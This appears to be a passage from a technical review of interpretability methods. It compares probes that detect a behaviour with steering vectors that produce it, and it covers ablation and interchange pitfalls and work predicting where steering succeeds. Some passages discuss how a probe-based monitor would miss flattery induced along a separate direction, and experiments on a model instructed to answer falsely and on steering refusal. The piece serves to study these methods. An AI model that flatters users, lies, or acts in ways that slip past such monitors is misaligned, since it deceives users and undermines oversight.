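To test whether a detector and a producer correspond, a researcher can steer the model along each one's direction and measure both the probe's reading and the model's behavior. Suppose she has a probe that detects when a model is about to flatter the user, and a steering vector that causes the model to flatter. She tests both on 500 new prompts, with steering strengths set so that their side effects are equal. The numbers in this table are invented.

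| Push | Flattery reading at a later layer, in standard deviations | Flattering replies |
|---|---|---|
| Along the probe | +1.6 | +4 points |
| Along the steering vector | +0.2 | +35 points |
| Largest change from 19 random directions | 0.2 | 3 points |

She measures the effect with a new probe at a later layer because pushing activations along a probe's direction necessarily raises that probe's own score. The new probe's score rises by 1.6, so the change persists through the layers in between. But the share of flattering replies rises by only 4 percentage points, little more than with the best random direction. With 500 prompts per condition and a share near one half, the standard error of such a difference is about 3 points, so the probe's direction may not affect flattery at all.

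The steering vector produces a lot of flattery without changing the later probe's reading, so a monitor based on that probe would miss flattery produced this way. The detector and the producer are therefore separate, at least at this layer and for these prompts.

If the steering vector had raised the reading by 1.5, the monitor would detect the flattery that the vector causes, even though the probe's direction would still be useless for steering. If pushing along the probe's direction had also raised flattery by 30 points, she could treat the two directions as corresponding for practical purposes, whatever the angle between them. If pushing along the probe's direction had produced flattery but the steering vector had not changed the reading, the vector might be acting on a later stage of the same process.

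Tiwari and colleagues ran an experiment of this type on Gemma-2-9B, telling the model to give wrong answers when asked whether statements were true or false. A truth probe separated the true statements from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They then ranked sparse autoencoder features by how closely each decoder vector aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each feature. The top 200 features in the two rankings had 22 in common, compared with 2.4 expected by chance.

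They ablated sets of 16 features and measured how many answers changed and how far the probe's score moved, relative to its original value.

| Features ablated | Answers changed | Shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest actual contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
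| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Ablating the features most aligned with the probe moved its score three times as far as ablating the features high in both rankings, but changed half as many answers. Tiwari and colleagues emphasize this separation. But in the top row, the features that contributed most to the probe's score in practice had the largest effect on both measures. Ablating a feature that is closely aligned with a probe does little if the feature is rarely active. The results therefore mainly suggest that a probe's weights should be read together with how active the features are. They are weaker evidence that the probe detects something the model ignores. Ablating the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers.

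The coherence check required only that the answer still be "True" or "False", and every answer passed. In a separate run that ablated the features high in both rankings, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", apparently because ablation removed a bias toward the word "True". The model did not become more honest, and its accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

### A swap that succeeds for the wrong reason

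An interchange along a single direction can give a perfect result by combining a detector that has no effect with a producer that the model never uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that has three hidden units. For an input x, the units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 2h₂ + h₃

so the output always equals x. Unit h₁ contains the input but has no effect on the output, which makes it a pure detector. Unit h₂ would affect the output, but it is always zero. Only h₃ carries the input to the output.

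We can also swap along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which does not involve h₃. With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, the hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had swapped h₃. Along this direction, the difference between the two inputs comes from h₁, and the effect on the output comes from h₂. Swapping h₁ or h₂ alone would not change the output.

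Alignment search can find such directions because it optimizes only the output. Makelov and colleagues looked for one in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences. In one, Mary and John go shopping, and John gives some milk to someone whose name the model must supply. The answer is Mary, and the order in which the two names first appear helps the model find it. Swapping all the neuron activations in one layer between sentences with different orders did not push the model toward the wrong name. But swapping them along a single direction found by alignment search closed 46.7% of the gap between the two names' scores. They then removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore. This should have made little difference if the direction was genuine, but the effect fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed a similar check. It made the model choose the wrong name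 in 74.8% of cases before the removal and 63.1% after it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed alignment search, dispute that this is an illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), they note that the suspicious direction in GPT-2 changed the model's final answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they would count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that a component that reliably closes half the gap between the two answers matters when several components contribute. Both measures are worth reporting, because a model whose confidence moves from 50.5% to 50.25% has also closed half the gap without changing its answer.

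Wu and colleagues also apply the removal check to the three-unit network and find that even h₃ fails it, keeping only 20% of its effect. They do not rescale the shortened vector to length one, as swapping along a direction normally requires. With rescaling, h₃ keeps its full effect, but so does the misleading direction. Either way, the check cannot identify the genuine direction in this network, though it may still be useful in a real layer, where the output has many dimensions.

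Wu and colleagues' practical advice, to fit a direction on many examples and test it on different ones, is easier to accept. In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues had fitted a direction to a single pair of facts, and many directions can turn one particular answer into another. Following this advice would not expose the misleading direction in the three-unit network, because it works for every input. Testing the suspected detector and producer separately would expose it, because h₁ never affects the output and h₂ never varies with the input.

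### Ablations that remove too much or too little

An ablation is informative about a concept only if it removes all of the concept and little else. Jayabahu's ablations did not remove all of it, since a new probe could still recover the true bit afterward. Removing more dimensions makes the ablation more complete but also more likely to damage other abilities. If a model stops refusing after it loses 50 dimensions, it may have lost the concept of harm or the ability to follow the conversation. A researcher can check this by removing 50 other dimensions with the same total variance and by testing the model on unrelated tasks.

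Side effects complicate Tiwari and colleagues' comparison too. The features high in both rankings changed twice as many answers as the features most aligned with the probe, but they also changed the model's next-token predictions about twice as much (a KL divergence of 0.11 against 0.05). Part of that change is the switch between "True" and "False" itself, so the two sets may still differ in how specifically they affect the answer. Measuring the KL divergence on neutral text would show whether they do.

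Redundancy causes the opposite mistake. Suppose a model refuses if either of two components signals harm. Activating one component on a harmless request causes a refusal, but ablating one on a harmful request changes nothing, because the other still signals harm. Someone who ran only the ablation would wrongly conclude that the component has no role. Makelov and colleagues cite evidence that large language models have backup components, which are normally inactive but can take over after an ablation. Ablating both components together would reveal their role, though finding the backup may require a search.

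A concept can also be spread across components so that none has an effect alone. Wu and colleagues ran alignment search on the attention heads (the units within an attention layer) that supply GPT-2 with the order of the names. Swapping at any single head changed the answer correctly in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for the whole attention layer's output and about 69% for the residual stream just after that layer.

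### Predicting where steering will work

Interventions take many runs of the model, so a quicker way to find promising directions would be useful. The cosine between a detector and a producer is quick to compute but unreliable, as seen in the formatting habit that Galeone and colleagues studied. Braun and colleagues report that steering vectors for the same behavior, computed from differently worded prompts, had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86 but worked about equally well.

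Cosines were more informative when Braun and colleagues compared individual examples of a behavior. For each example, they took the difference between a hidden state with the behavior and one without. When these differences pointed in similar directions, their average steered better and moved fewer prompts the wrong way. Steering also worked better when the two classes were well separated along the mean difference. One exception is truthfulness in Gemma, which Sadeghi and Becker could steer with a mean difference that barely detected it.

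Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, uses the logit lens to make a prediction for each layer. The measure, called linear accessibility, is

A = (prompts whose top logit-lens token is the correct answer) / (all prompts)

Billa compared it with steering by mean differences on 24 two-way distinctions in five models. The rank correlation between a distinction's highest A at any layer and its strongest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91. The accuracy of a trained probe did not show where steering would work, because it was above 93% at every layer tested, including early layers where steering had no effect.

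In Gemma-2-2B, A was zero at the middle layer for questions about places, and steering there failed. At layer 22 of 26, steering toward "Paris" made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Billa attributes the middle-layer failure to nonlinear encoding. But the trained probe that succeeded in early layers is linear, so the information there seems more likely to be linearly readable in directions that do not yet match the output tokens.

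The correlations are high partly because A and the steering effect both measure the probability of a single next token. Distinctions with an A of nearly zero also had almost no steering effect, which inflates the correlation. Among distinctions with A above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models but stayed above 0.8 in three others. Across five more varied tasks, the correlation between highest A and steering effect was only 0.18. For one of these tasks, geography, the method chose a layer where steering had only 0.1% of the effect it had at the best layer.

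Two further failures show what the measure leaves out. For odd and even numbers, A reached 0.27 but steering did almost nothing, because the mean difference did not promote the word "odd". For gender, A was 0.50 and the vector did promote "she", yet the word's probability rose by only about 0.01. It started at about 0.4, which left plenty of room to rise, though Billa suggests it left little. Linear accessibility is best suited to finding late layers where a vector can promote a particular word. It is less useful for behaviors like abstention, which researchers have steered successfully from the middle layers.

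*Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict the smallest dose of a sparse autoencoder feature that raises a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. It finds that a feature needs a smaller dose if its decoder vector is crowded, meaning that it has many close neighbors. Pushing along one vector by α also pushes along a neighbor by about α times their cosine, so neighbors related to refusal add to the effect. In the layer of Gemma-2-9B where the relationship was strongest, the rank correlation between crowding and dose was −0.546. The neighbors of features that were easy to steer were about 3.4 times as aligned with refusal as the neighbors of features that were hard to steer.

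This predicts which features need less force, but it barely predicts how much force each one needs. The relationship disappeared in the deepest layer tested in Gemma-2-2B, and in Qwen3-8B, more crowded features were less likely to reach the target at all. The method also still requires some interventions, because Khan and colleagues first used a version of Arad and colleagues' output score to discard features with little effect on the output. They did not test side effects, which could be worse for crowded features if some neighbors have nothing to do with refusal. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) is motivated by the same concern.

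Neither of these methods compares a detector with a producer. Tiwari and colleagues' sensitivity ranking comes closer because it estimates how much a small change in each feature would affect the output. Features selected by this ranking alone changed only 5.4% of answers, no better than features selected by alignment with the probe. Features that ranked high on both changed 12.1%, so combining the rankings can produce a better list of candidates to test.
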